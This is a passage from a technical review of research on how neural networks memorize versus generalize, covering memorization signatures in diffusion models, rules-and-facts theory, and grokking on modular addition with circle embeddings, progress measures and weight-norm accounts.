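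Other results surprised him. The training images that the network misclassified were spread almost evenly over the whole range of scores. He had expected them to have low scores, since the network had apparently failed to learn them. In networks that he stopped early, after between 1 and 40 iterations, the errors leaned slightly towards high scores. Weight decay barely changed the curve, and the small change went against his prediction. A randomly initialized network gave almost the same curve as a trained one, with the images in a similar order.

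The leverage formula explains much of this:

| What Hobbhahn varied | What he found | What the formula implies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hidden units | Same shape, higher scores in wider networks | The scores add up to the rank, which usually grows with width |
| Number of training images | Flatter curves for larger sets | The average must fall, but the curve need not flatten |
| Weight decay | Almost no effect | Shrinking all hidden vectors by one factor cancels out |
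| Scaling of the images | Thick digits looked exceptional unless all images had the same length | A longer hidden vector has a higher score |

More generally, any invertible linear change of the hidden layer leaves every score the same, because M changes along with the vectors, so training can rotate and stretch the hidden space without affecting D*.

In a wide layer with random weights and ReLU units, the dot product of two hidden vectors depends almost entirely on the lengths of the two images and the angle between them. The scores therefore barely depend on the particular random weights, which explains why different random networks give similar scores. This doesn't explain why training changes the scores so little. A likely reason is that a network this wide can fit MNIST without changing its hidden layer much, but this is a guess.

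We should also expect the errors to be spread out, because the formula contains no labels. In the three-point example, if the answers are 1, 1 and 1, the smallest weights that fit are (1, 0), and the model would still answer 1 for the third point if that point were left out of training. If the third answer is 5 instead, the weights become (1, 4), and without the third point the model would answer 1 instead of 5. D* is 1 in both cases, although the third answer is inferred from the others in the first and memorized in the second.

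For linear regression, the connection with counterfactual memorization is exact. If the fitted model has an error of eᵢ on example i, and D*ᵢ is below 1, refitting without that example gives an error of eᵢ/(1 − D*ᵢ). When D*ᵢ is 0.01, leaving the example out increases its error by about 1%, and when D*ᵢ is 0.9, the error becomes ten times larger. Leverage determines how strongly an example can pull the fit towards its own answer, but there is only something to memorize if that answer differs from what the other examples predict.

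D* therefore measures how unusual an input is in the hidden layer. The random networks give similar scores before they could have memorized anything. Unusual inputs may well be memorized more often, so the score could still help choose candidates. The change in an example's score during training might be a better indicator of memorization than the score itself.

Hobbhahn also applied D* to the autoencoder and saw the scores change from high and flat to lower and sloping as the training set grew. The drop would occur in any case, as with the original dimensionality, so the slope is better evidence of a change in what the network stores. He computed the scores by numerical search and warned that an unfinished search gives curves that look sensible but are wrong. As a check, he used the fact that the scores should add up to the number of active hidden units. That sum is the rank in the formula,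 which makes the search unnecessary.

### Basins around training images

Researchers can follow individual training images more directly in diffusion models. To remove noise, a diffusion model estimates the score, the direction of change that most quickly makes a noisy image more probable. (This score is unrelated to scores like D*.) The negative logarithm of probability, called energy, can be pictured as height in a landscape. Denoising moves an image downhill, and the basin of a low point is the region from which denoising leads to that point. If a model minimized its training loss perfectly, every low point would be a training image, and the model could generate only those images.

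In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) looked for such basins before any copies appeared in the output. They mainly used the score divergence, which measures how strongly the arrows of the score point inwards around an image. In one dimension, a bell-shaped peak of width σ has a divergence of −1/σ², so narrowing the peak from 1 to 0.1 takes the divergence from −1 to −100. For images, they placed a small ball around each image and averaged how far the arrows on the ball's surface pointed outwards. The average is negative if the image sits in a basin.

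They trained a model on 1,024 small photographs of faces from the CelebA collection. A generated image counted as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The signs appeared in this order:

| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | The loss on held-out images reached its minimum |
| 65,000 | Divergence around training images separated from divergence around held-out images |
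| 90,000 | The first copies appeared among generated images |
| 155,000 | Copies exceeded 1% of generated images |

The basins were therefore measurable 25,000 steps before the first copy. The held-out loss was an earlier sign of trouble, since it had started rising 20,000 steps before the basins were measurable. But someone who receives a finished model usually has neither its training history nor its training set. They can use generated images in place of training images when comparing divergence with held-out images, because generated and training images had almost the same divergence. Both the separation and the first copies came later for larger training sets, roughly in proportion to the number of images.

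Verma and colleagues also found a way to reach basins that ordinary generation misses. They took a generated image, added some noise, removed it with the model, and repeated this hundreds of times. In a model trained on 4,096 faces, 0.1% of ordinary outputs were copies, and after 500 cycles the share was above 30%. At an earlier checkpoint without any copies, cycling also produced some. For a model that has learned its training set exactly, they prove that a cycle starting at a training image fails to return to it with probability at most

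½ Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/8q),

where dⱼ is the distance to each other training image and q is the variance of the added noise. The images that hold on to a trajectory best are the isolated ones, so unusual inputs again have an advantage.

Some basins contain no training image. On CIFAR-10, about 51% of trajectories at an early checkpoint settled into images that matched no single training image, such as stripes or nearly uniform colours. This share fell to 16% and then to about 1% later in training. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, varied the amount of data instead of training time and found a similar state between memorization and generalization, in which image models formed attractors that blended several training images. These attractors also had larger basins and higher energy curvature than new images from a generalizing model. In models that generate text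 by a similar process, more training data shrank the basins around training sentences and enlarged those around unseen ones, until the models could repair damaged sentences of either kind equally well. A basin around a training example is therefore evidence of memorization only if comparable held-out examples lack one.

This geometric method works to some extent on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used text-to-image model, but it isn't clearly a better detector than simpler measurements. Verma and colleagues compared the divergence with and without the prompt, using 500 memorized prompts and 2,000 others. At a 1% false-alarm rate, cycling raised the share of memorized prompts detected from 52.6% to 86.6%. An existing detector that needs no cycling found 83.8%, and was better overall at ranking memorized prompts above others. The new method did better when the other prompts came from the model's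 own training distribution, and worse for three other sources of prompts.

### Curvature that works for averages but not for single images

In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the curvature of the denoising loss. For an image x, they summed the squared second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This input-loss curvature measures how the loss curves as the image changes and the weights stay fixed, unlike the curvature of a loss landscape over weights.

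They trained models on subsets of CelebA and ImageNet and compared the average over training images with the average over held-out images. The training average rose with the share of copies, but it had started rising before copying accelerated. The gap between the two averages was a better sign. On CelebA, it appeared at the step where copying began to accelerate, both in a model trained on 128 faces and, much later, in one trained on 10,240.

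Sule and colleagues found that the held-out loss on ImageNet fell throughout training, even in models that eventually produced only copies, so it would have given no warning of copying. Verma and colleagues saw the held-out loss start to rise well before the first copy. The results probably differ because Verma and colleagues measured the loss at one very low noise level, where the details of individual images matter most, while Sule and colleagues averaged it over all noise levels.

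Curvature did much worse at identifying single images. When copying began, the copied images had higher curvature than the rest. But the model trained on 128 faces eventually reproduced all of them, some far more often than others, and by then an image's curvature did not predict how often it appeared. A signature can show that a model has begun to memorize without showing which images it has memorized most strongly. Even for the model as a whole, the proposed stopping rule triggered late, because most of the ImageNet models were already copying when the relative gap between the two averages peaked.

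For single images, Sule and colleagues turned to a counterfactual definition: how much more probable is image x under a model trained with it than under one trained without it? They link this to the change in loss on x when it is left out of training, which they bound by an expression that includes a constant and the term

1.5 κd²,

where d is the distance from x to the nearest other training image. Here κ is the curvature at x in the model trained without x, so calculating it requires retraining. The bound is also only an upper limit, and the constant may grow with the size of the training set. It suggests that an image with a near neighbour and low curvature has little room to be memorized, but it can't identify an image that has been.

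As a check, the team removed the ten most frequently copied images from each of two ImageNet training sets and retrained the models. The curvature at the removed images roughly followed the difference in loss between the old and new models until very late in training, when the curvature rose while the difference kept growing. The test was small, and the team describes the bound as a plausibility argument.

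### Room for a rule and for its exceptions

One network can hold both general rules and individual exceptions. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) work out what the network's hidden vectors must look like for both to work, in a case they can solve exactly. The inputs are random vectors. A fraction 1 − ε of them get the label +1 or −1 from a fixed linear rule, and the remaining fraction ε, the facts, get random labels. The training data are the same as for a rule with label noise, but here the learner should also recall the random labels, as one must recall the name of a capital city.

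A linear model can't both learn the rule and memorize the facts well once it has more examples than it can fit. Even if it matched the rule perfectly, it would get about half of the facts wrong. A very wide layer of fixed random units does better because of how it represents similarity. In high dimensions, two different random inputs are almost orthogonal, so their dot product ρ is small, on a scale where an input's dot product with itself is 1. Apart from a constant, the similarity of their hidden vectors is μ₁²ρ, and the similarity of an input's hidden vector with itself is μ₁² + μ⋆². Each example therefore has a shared part of size μ₁², which carries the linear rule, and a private part of size μ⋆², which overlaps with no other example.

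The private part plays a double role. It allows the model to store each training label, and on new inputs it acts just like regularization, the penalty λ on large weights. The reason is that λ and μ⋆² enter the solution of the regression only as a sum, while predictions on new inputs use only the shared part. For squared error, the rule comes out best when

(λ + μ⋆²)/μ₁² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

The right-hand side is the ratio of noise to signal in the labels. If 10% of the examples are facts, it is 0.94. If the private part supplies all of this, λ can be zero, and the model recalls every fact while learning the rule as well as this method allows. A layer of ReLU units has a ratio μ⋆²/μ₁² of only 0.36, and a layer with the smoother erf function has 0.09. In both cases, learning the rule best requires an explicit penalty, which reduces recall. If the private part is too large, recall is perfect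 but the model learns the rule less well.

In the case that Farné and colleagues plot, with 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the lowest rule error is 20.8%, close to the 20.1% of an ideal learner. The gap widens with more data, because the ideal learner's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, while this method's error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

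In this model, every example has its own part of the hidden space, whether or not its label follows the rule, so the hidden vectors don't show which examples are facts. Identifying the facts requires the output weights or the labels.

A network that learns its hidden layers may be less restricted. Farné and colleagues trained convolutional networks to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and added 1,228 cars with random labels. They froze each network's representation and refitted only the output weights with different penalties. With a random representation, the output weights that were best on new cats and dogs got many of the cars' labels wrong. With the representation from a four-layer network, the best output weights still reproduced every car's label. The researchers caution that the experiment does not show that depth is responsible. The task is also easier than the theoretical one in an important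 way, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can learn to separate them.

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) considers exceptions that conflict with the rule more directly. The model learns that item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and so on up to item 9. It also learns one exception, that item 6 beats item 4, which creates a loop of items 4, 5 and 6. It should remember the loop and still infer that item 3 beats item 7, a pair it has never seen.

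The conjunctivity factor α describes how the hidden layer represents a pair, ranging from a sum of separate parts for the two items (α = 0) to a separate direction for every pair (α = 1). One hidden layer of ReLU units has an α of about 0.15. Cheng and Lippl prove that the model's output for an unseen pair is always a difference of ranks, rⱼ − rₖ. For trained pairs, the output also includes a lookup term, which can store the loop. The model can't learn the exception at α = 0 because there is no lookup term, and it can't generalize at α = 1 because there are no useful ranks.

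In between, the exception can distort the ranks of items outside the loop. Suppose the lookup term handles only the three pairs in the loop. If regularization penalizes lookup heavily, as it does for small α, the solution with the lowest penalty makes the ranks equal inside the loop: 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3. Item 3 beats item 7 by 2. If the penalty on lookup is light, the model shrinks the ranks instead, and in the extreme case they become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, 0, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5. Item 7 now wrongly beats item 3 by 1. The model succeeds at both tasks when α is small but nonzero and there is little regularization. Stronger regularization first weakens the memory of the loop. It can also reverse the order of items 3 and 7, so here it harms generalization too.

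Cheng and Lippl tested these predictions on small Llama and Qwen language models, which they trained further on questions such as which of two invented sports teams was likely to win. The models usually ordered unseen pairs correctly within items 1 to 3 and within items 7 to 9. Their answers across the loop were much less consistent, and some models did worse than chance. When only the output layer of a Qwen model was trained, stronger regularization eventually made it systematically wrong about items 3 and 7. Adding ordered items outside the loop reduced performance more than lengthening the loop did, as the theory predicts.

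## Circles and other structure in the embeddings of grokking networks

Modular addition, the usual test case for grokking, has a known geometric solution that places the numbers on a circle. When a grokking network moves from memorizing to generalizing, its embeddings of the numbers often change from disordered to orderly, so order is a natural candidate for a signature of generalization.

### Adding numbers on a circle

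Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. With modulus p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. All the possible sums fit in a table with p × p cells. The network trains on some of the cells and is tested on the rest. It receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 3 comes after 2.

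A lookup table stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, so storing 1 + 2 = 3 doesn't help it answer 4 + 4. For a modulus of 113, it would get about one in 113 of the missing pairs right by guessing. A table that ignores the order of the two numbers does better, because it can answer 2 + 1 after storing 1 + 2. If training covers 30% of the pairs, this alone gives a test accuracy of about 30%, even though the table does no addition.

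A network first converts each symbol into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and the numbers sit in order, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. For a modulus of 5, they are at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The sum of two embeddings is then

E_a + E_b = 2 cos(π(a − b)/p) · (cos(π(a + b)/p), sin(π(a + b)/p)).

The part in the second bracket depends only on a + b and sets the direction. The factor in front depends only on a − b and sets the length, and it reverses the direction if it is negative. Three different pairs give the answer 3:

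| Pair | Length of the sum | Direction of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 2 | 288° |
| 1 + 2 | 1.62 | 108° |
| 0 + 3 | 0.62 | 288° |

All three sums lie on one line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. Doubling the angle makes the two ends of a line equivalent. Here, 108° becomes 216°, and 288° becomes 576°, which is also 216°, the angle of the number 3 on the circle. A network that computes its answer from the line can therefore fill in cells that were not in its training data.

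### Rings and parallelograms

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to complete tables for various operations. For division modulo 97, with half the table as training data, the network reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to reach similar test accuracy. No network generalized on x³ + xy² + y within the allotted time, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

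They also plotted the output weights of networks that had generalized. In some networks trained on modular addition, the numbers formed a ring when joined in steps of 8. This can happen when the numbers lie on a circle but not in their usual order. For modulus p, a circle of frequency k places the number n at kn/p of a full turn. With frequency 12 and modulus 97, adding 8 moves a number by 96/97 of a turn, so n and n + 8 are neighbours. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. But plots of generalizing networks alone can't show that memorizing networks lack such rings.

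Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, turned this kind of order into a number. Their main toy network learns ordinary addition. It adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Suppose that 6 + 8 = 14 is in the training set and that E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈. The decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8, so it must answer 14 there too. The four embeddings form a parallelogram, and the representation quality index is

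RQI = parallelograms present / parallelograms possible,

where the possible ones are those whose two pairs of numbers have equal sums. Numbers spaced evenly along a line score 1, and random embeddings almost always score 0. The accuracy that Liu and colleagues predicted from the embeddings agreed well with the accuracy they measured.

Their theory also explains why parallelograms form. If both 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 are in the training set, and the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, then the embeddings of 5 and 9 must have the same sum as those of 6 and 8. Each such match gives an equation that the embeddings must satisfy. With enough training pairs, the only solutions are evenly spaced lines, which can have any position and scale. For the numbers 0 to 9, this happened once the training set covered about 40% of the table, both in theory and in trained networks.

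The close link between parallelograms and generalization is partly built into this network, because its decoder receives only the sum of the two embeddings. The index also fails for the circle. Two different chords of a circle share a midpoint only if both are diameters, and when an odd number of points are evenly spaced, no two are diametrically opposite. A perfect circle for modular addition with an odd modulus therefore contains no parallelograms and scores 0, although it is the right structure for the task. Liu and colleagues suggest a possible remedy in measuring the distance between two points by how differently the decoder responds to them.

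A circle also doesn't force a network to generalize, as a parallelogram does here. The embeddings of 1 and 2 add up to a different point than those of 0 and 3, so a decoder could give the two sums unrelated answers. Generalization depends on how the later layers use the circle.

### The Fourier circuit and its progress measures

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the later layers do. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for modulus 113. Its embeddings contained sines and cosines of the numbers at a few frequencies, which amounts to several circles in different planes. The network used five of these, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. From them it computed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), where w = 2πk/p for frequency k, and gave each candidate answer c a score proportional to

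cos(w(a + b − c)),

added up over the five frequencies. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other.

Combining several frequencies separates the right answer's score more clearly from the scores of wrong answers. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

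The evidence that the network used this method comes from changing its outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The embeddings alone would have been slightly misleading, because they contained a sixth strong frequency that the later layers hardly used.

Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to track the circuit's development during training. They computed a restricted loss by keeping only the circuit's terms at these frequencies in the output, and an excluded loss by removing those terms and measuring the loss on the training data. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five has little effect on them, but the circuit depends on those five.

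| Training epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Continues to fall | Drops suddenly |

The network was building its general solution for thousands of epochs before test performance improved. Test loss dropped last, when weight decay removed the memorized solution. The sum of squared weights fell in both later phases, as expected from the weight-norm account of grokking in *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022).

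A purely geometric measure changed later. Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how strongly the embeddings and output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies (it is low when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate). The coefficient rose sharply only in the last phase, together with test performance. A network can therefore contain most of a general solution before its weights are strongly concentrated on a few frequencies.

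Computing the two losses requires the key frequencies of the finished network, which limits their use as a warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the transition would happen, and their measures work only for this task.

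### Clocks and pizzas

A circular embedding can support more than one algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59. Both learned circular embeddings but combined them differently.

Their "clock" network used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. It multiplies coordinates according to the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

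and does the same for the sine. The result is a point on the circle at the position of a + b, whatever the difference between a and b. The multiplication relies on attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much weight each input gets.

In the "pizza" network, the researchers had fixed the attention so that both inputs always got the same weight. This network averages the two embeddings and determines which line through the centre the average lies on, as in the example with modulus 5. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. Reading off the slice takes no multiplication, only absolute values, which ReLU units can supply because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The score for answer c becomes

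|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is close to the centre, where the slices meet. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The clock network reached 100% with three circles.

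Plots of the embeddings show circles in both the pizza and clock networks, so Zhong and colleagues used the networks' outputs to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the scores of correct answers vary among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to their variation among all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. They also compared how the output responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The similarity between the responses was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

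The pizza network also had three extra circles that barely contributed to its answers. Its accuracy was only 16.7% when it used these circles alone. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles compensated for weaknesses in the main ones earlier in training, and that the network later stopped using them. Other networks in the study solved the task with embeddings along lines or more complicated curves. A network can therefore generalize without circles, and the presence of a circle doesn't show that the network uses it.

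### Spectral entropy

Fourier measures require knowing the solution in advance, so researchers have looked for measures that need no such knowledge. One simple idea is that a general solution concentrates the hidden vectors in few dimensions. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured this in the layer before the output. They took the variances λ₁, …, λ_d of the hidden vectors along their d principal directions, divided each by the total to get shares qₖ, and computed

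H = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ / log d.

H is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 0 if a single direction has all of it. Five circles of equal size in separate planes spread the variance evenly over ten directions, so in 128 dimensions H is log 10 / log 128, or 0.47.

The main experiment trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 from ten random starts. Test accuracy reached 99% after 14,360 steps on average. In every run, H dropped by more than 0.05 within a 1,000-step window before test accuracy reached 99%, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

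Truong and colleagues also report a critical threshold of 0.609, which corresponds to an even spread over about 19 dimensions. This is the average value of H at grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since H falls steadily, some runs must have generalized before reaching the threshold. The rapid drop therefore provides the 1,020-step lead, and the threshold is not a reliable warning.

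To test whether the drop contributes to grokking, they mixed 10% of another example's hidden vector into each hidden vector during training. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. In a further experiment, they also forced the weight norm to follow its usual course, and grokking was delayed by about 8,300 steps. Changes in the norm are therefore unlikely to explain the delay.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate entropy. Mixing in an unrelated vector multiplies all the variances by the same factor, 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves H unchanged. H stayed high because the network trained differently on blurred inputs, and blurred inputs could delay generalization in other ways too. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that side effects of the mixing could account for some of the delay.

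The most informative control is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41. It memorized the training set within 500 steps, and H then fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold. But test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps, and the hidden vectors barely matched the sines and cosines that solve the task. A transformer trained on the same task grokked after about 1,600 steps.

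Low entropy alone therefore can't identify generalization. Entropy is low whenever the hidden vectors concentrate in a few directions, whether or not those directions are useful for new inputs. Even among networks that generalize, its value depends on the task. When the task was combining permutations of five objects, H averaged 0.655 at grokking, and only five of the ten runs showed the rapid drop beforehand.

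### Distances between and within classes

Entropy ignores which answer belongs to which hidden vector. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, uses this information, also in the layer before the output. The inter/intra-class distance ratio is

ILDR = mean squared distance between class centres / mean squared distance of hidden vectors from their own class centre.

A class here is the set of all pairs with the same answer. Golwala computes the ratio on held-out pairs, so tight groups of memorized training examples can't raise it.

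For the circle with modulus 5, the ratio depends strongly on the layer and the algorithm. In the plain sum of two embeddings, the points for each answer lie on their own line but balance around the origin, so all five class centres are there and the ratio is 0. After a pizza network has doubled the angle, the hidden vectors for each answer have their own direction but differ in length, and the ratio is about 12.9. An ideal clock puts all pairs with the same answer at the same point, so the ratio is infinite. All three arrangements contain enough information to answer every pair correctly, so no single cutoff for the ratio could work for them all.

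Golwala uses a relative cutoff, raising a flag when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. For a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 97, the flag came on average 950 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, with a standard deviation of 250 over eight runs. The networks passed 95% between steps 4,200 and 5,900. A similar flag based on a falling weight norm came on average 450 steps after accuracy passed that mark.

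How early the flag appears depends on how slow the transition is. With 20% of the table as training data, the flag appeared 3,400 steps before grokking. With 40% it appeared 500 steps after grokking, and with 50% it appeared at the same time. On permutations of five objects, the flag appeared 14,800 steps early, but in that case the weight norm also signaled the transition 12,600 steps early. Each result comes from a single run on a small network.

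Some of the lead also comes from choosing 95% as the endpoint. In five further runs, Golwala found test accuracies between 7.1% and 99.3% 200 steps after the flag, while chance is about 1%. A flag at, say, 5% test accuracy might have given much of the same warning. It would have needed the same held-out pairs and labels as the ratio, but less computation.

Golwala also changed the weight decay when the flag went up. Reducing it to a tenth delayed grokking from an average of 5,567 steps to 16,267, and increasing it made grokking happen slightly earlier. This confirms that weight decay still matters at that point. Showing that the flag marks a special moment would require making the same changes at other times.

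### Readings taken too early

A measure can be correct and still mislead if the network is changing when someone takes the reading. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, examines this problem for effective rank, which counts how many directions a matrix really uses. (Truong is also first author of the entropy paper.) The singular values σᵢ of a matrix are its strengths along independent directions. With sᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ², the effective rank is

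exp(−Σᵢ sᵢ log sᵢ).

Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10. The formula uses the same entropy as H, but Truong applies it to the embedding weights instead of hidden vectors.

The main experiment trained MLPs on addition modulo 59, with the total weight norm held fixed at one of nine levels. Training continued for 200,000 steps, long after most of the networks had generalized. In the networks that grokked fastest, the effective rank of the embeddings was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90%, and it eventually fell to about 7. Across all the levels at which the embeddings compressed, the effective rank at 90% test accuracy was typically three to five times its final value. The embeddings compressed a median of 18,000 steps after grokking, about as long as grokking had taken.

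Two neighbouring norm levels show what an early reading can hide:

| Norm, relative to its natural value at grokking | Effective rank at grokking | Effective rank at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| 1.05 | 48 | 12 |

The two networks look alike at grokking, but only one later compresses. The other reached about 99% test accuracy while its effective rank stayed at 42, so it is also a counterexample to the claim that generalization requires low rank. Truong treats it as a borderline case because it never reached 100%, but few people would say that a network with 99% test accuracy had only memorized its training data.

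The early excess also appeared without a fixed norm, for other measures of rank, and in a one-layer transformer, where the reading at grokking was 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Its size depended on the architecture. Without LayerNorm, which rescales the hidden vectors, 87% of the compression had happened by the time of grokking, compared with 25% with it, though this comparison used few runs. Waiting for the measure to level off doesn't always solve the problem, because some MLPs stayed at a rank of about 22 for a while after grokking and then fell to about 4. This is a warning about method, as Truong names no published study that reached a wrong conclusion from an early reading.

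These MLPs learned modular addition, so the MLP in the entropy paper failed for a more specific reason than its lack of attention. Knowing the architecture would therefore not have been enough to interpret the low entropy correctly.

### Orderly embeddings of arbitrary facts

Treating structure in the embeddings as evidence of generalization assumes that a network that only stores facts would not develop such structure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with facts that follow no rule.

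Their facts are the links in a graph, a large network of nodes in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. Each node is an arbitrary symbol, and each training example gives one node and asks for a neighbour. The links are arbitrary too, so the model can't work out one from the others and has to store each of them.

A network could do this in two ways. In associative memory, the embeddings Φ are random and nearly orthogonal, and a separate matrix W holds the links. The score for v as a neighbour of u is

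Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W = Σ Φ(x)Φ(y)ᵀ over all linked pairs x, y.

This is a lookup table, because multiplying by Φ(u) and Φ(v) picks out the entry for that pair. In geometric memory, the score is Φ(u) · Φ(v), and the positions of the embeddings encode the links. Nodes a few links apart also end up fairly close together, even if they never appeared in the same training example.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found geometric memory in a transformer trained only on single links: the embedding of the last node on a path was closer to the first node of the same path than to the first nodes of other paths. They then trained such models further to predict a path's first node from its last, and the models did well on paths held out of this further training. When the researchers trained on both tasks together, accuracy on unseen paths was as high as 100%, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Chance accuracy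 is one divided by the number of paths.

They also tested the obvious explanations for why the order appears:

- The new task can't be the cause, because the order appears when the model trains on single links alone.
- Lack of room for a lookup table can't be the cause either. When the researchers froze random embeddings in small models, the same architectures learned the links associatively.
- Associative memory is not harder to find. In a small graph it formed within two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100.
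- For sparse graphs like these, a lookup table needs at most about twice as much storage as the geometry, and sometimes no more.

Weight decay was not necessary for this order to appear. Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly explain the order in a simpler model with only an embedding layer and an output layer that share their weights. As this model trains, its embeddings settle into a few directions that vary slowly between neighbouring nodes and so describe the large-scale shape of the graph. Why deeper networks learn a geometry instead of a lookup table is still unknown.

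In the simplest graph, the arbitrary facts link the nodes in a closed ring, and the slowest-varying directions are a sine and a cosine around the ring. The two-layer model learned just two dimensions for such a graph, so its embeddings form a circle. A circle can therefore come from learning a rule for modular addition or from storing a list of arbitrary neighbours. The order of events doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the lookup table forms before the geometry here, much as in grokking.

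The geometry helps with new questions, as the unseen paths show, but it can't supply a missing fact. Suppose we leave one link of the ring out of training. The remaining links form a chain, and the slowest-varying direction puts the two ends of a chain at opposite extremes, so nothing in the embeddings indicates that the ends should be neighbours. By contrast, a network that uses its circle for modular addition still answers 3 for 1 + 2 when we leave that sum out of the training table.

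## Weight norm as a sign of generalization

Measures of embedding structure must be applied to the right layer and often work only for certain tasks. The weight norm is easier to use because every network has one and computing it requires no data. In many grokking experiments, it rises while the network memorizes and falls as the network generalizes. There is also a simple argument that memorizing should require larger weights.

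### What it costs to store an example

Suppose a linear model has to output +1 or −1 for each of T inputs of length 1. Every input has a component of 0.1 or −0.1 along one shared direction, and the sign of this component gives the right answer. The rest of each input is orthogonal to the shared direction and to the rest of every other input. To use the rule, the model needs a weight vector of length 10 along the shared direction, however many examples there are. To store the answers instead, it needs a separate weight component for each example. Each component adds about 1 to the squared norm, so the total norm is about √T. Storing the answers therefore takes a smaller norm than the rule for 25 examples (about 5 against 10), the same norm for 99, and a larger one for 400 (about 20 against 10).

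The smallest weights that fit all T examples combine both methods, with the rule supplying T/(T + 99) of each answer. That is about 20% for 25 examples and 80% for 400. Only the rule's share carries over to a new input, because the stored pieces don't overlap with that input. Weight decay, which favours small weights, therefore favours the rule more strongly as the dataset grows.

Varma, Shah and colleagues make this argument for neural networks in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). A circuit is a part of the network that produces answers by one method, and it is more efficient if it reaches the same loss with a smaller weight norm. On their account, grokking happens when a network can form both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, the generalizing one is more efficient, and the memorizing one forms faster. The network first fits its training set by memorizing, and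 weight decay then gradually shifts it toward the generalizing circuit. Since only the memorizing circuit needs a larger norm as the dataset grows, there should be a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient. A network that has grokked should then lose its ability to generalize if it trains further on a dataset below that size, which they call ungrokking.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark describe a shell of moderate weight norm, the "Goldilocks zone", where networks perform well on test data. A network that starts with much larger weights can fit its training data with little change to them, and weight decay then slowly moves it into the shell. *Omnigrok* used unusually large initial weights to produce grokking on ordinary tasks such as MNIST, where it does not normally appear.

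This account predicts how long grokking takes. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. If nothing else changed them, the norm would shrink from w₀ to a target w_c in about

ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

steps. To halve the norm with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 takes about 700 steps. In practice the gradient pushes back and the process is slower, but the delay should still be roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found about this relation for four-layer MLPs on addition modulo 97. A tenfold increase in weight decay cut the average delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000. A further doubling stopped the networks from fitting even the training set.

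### The norm peak in double descent

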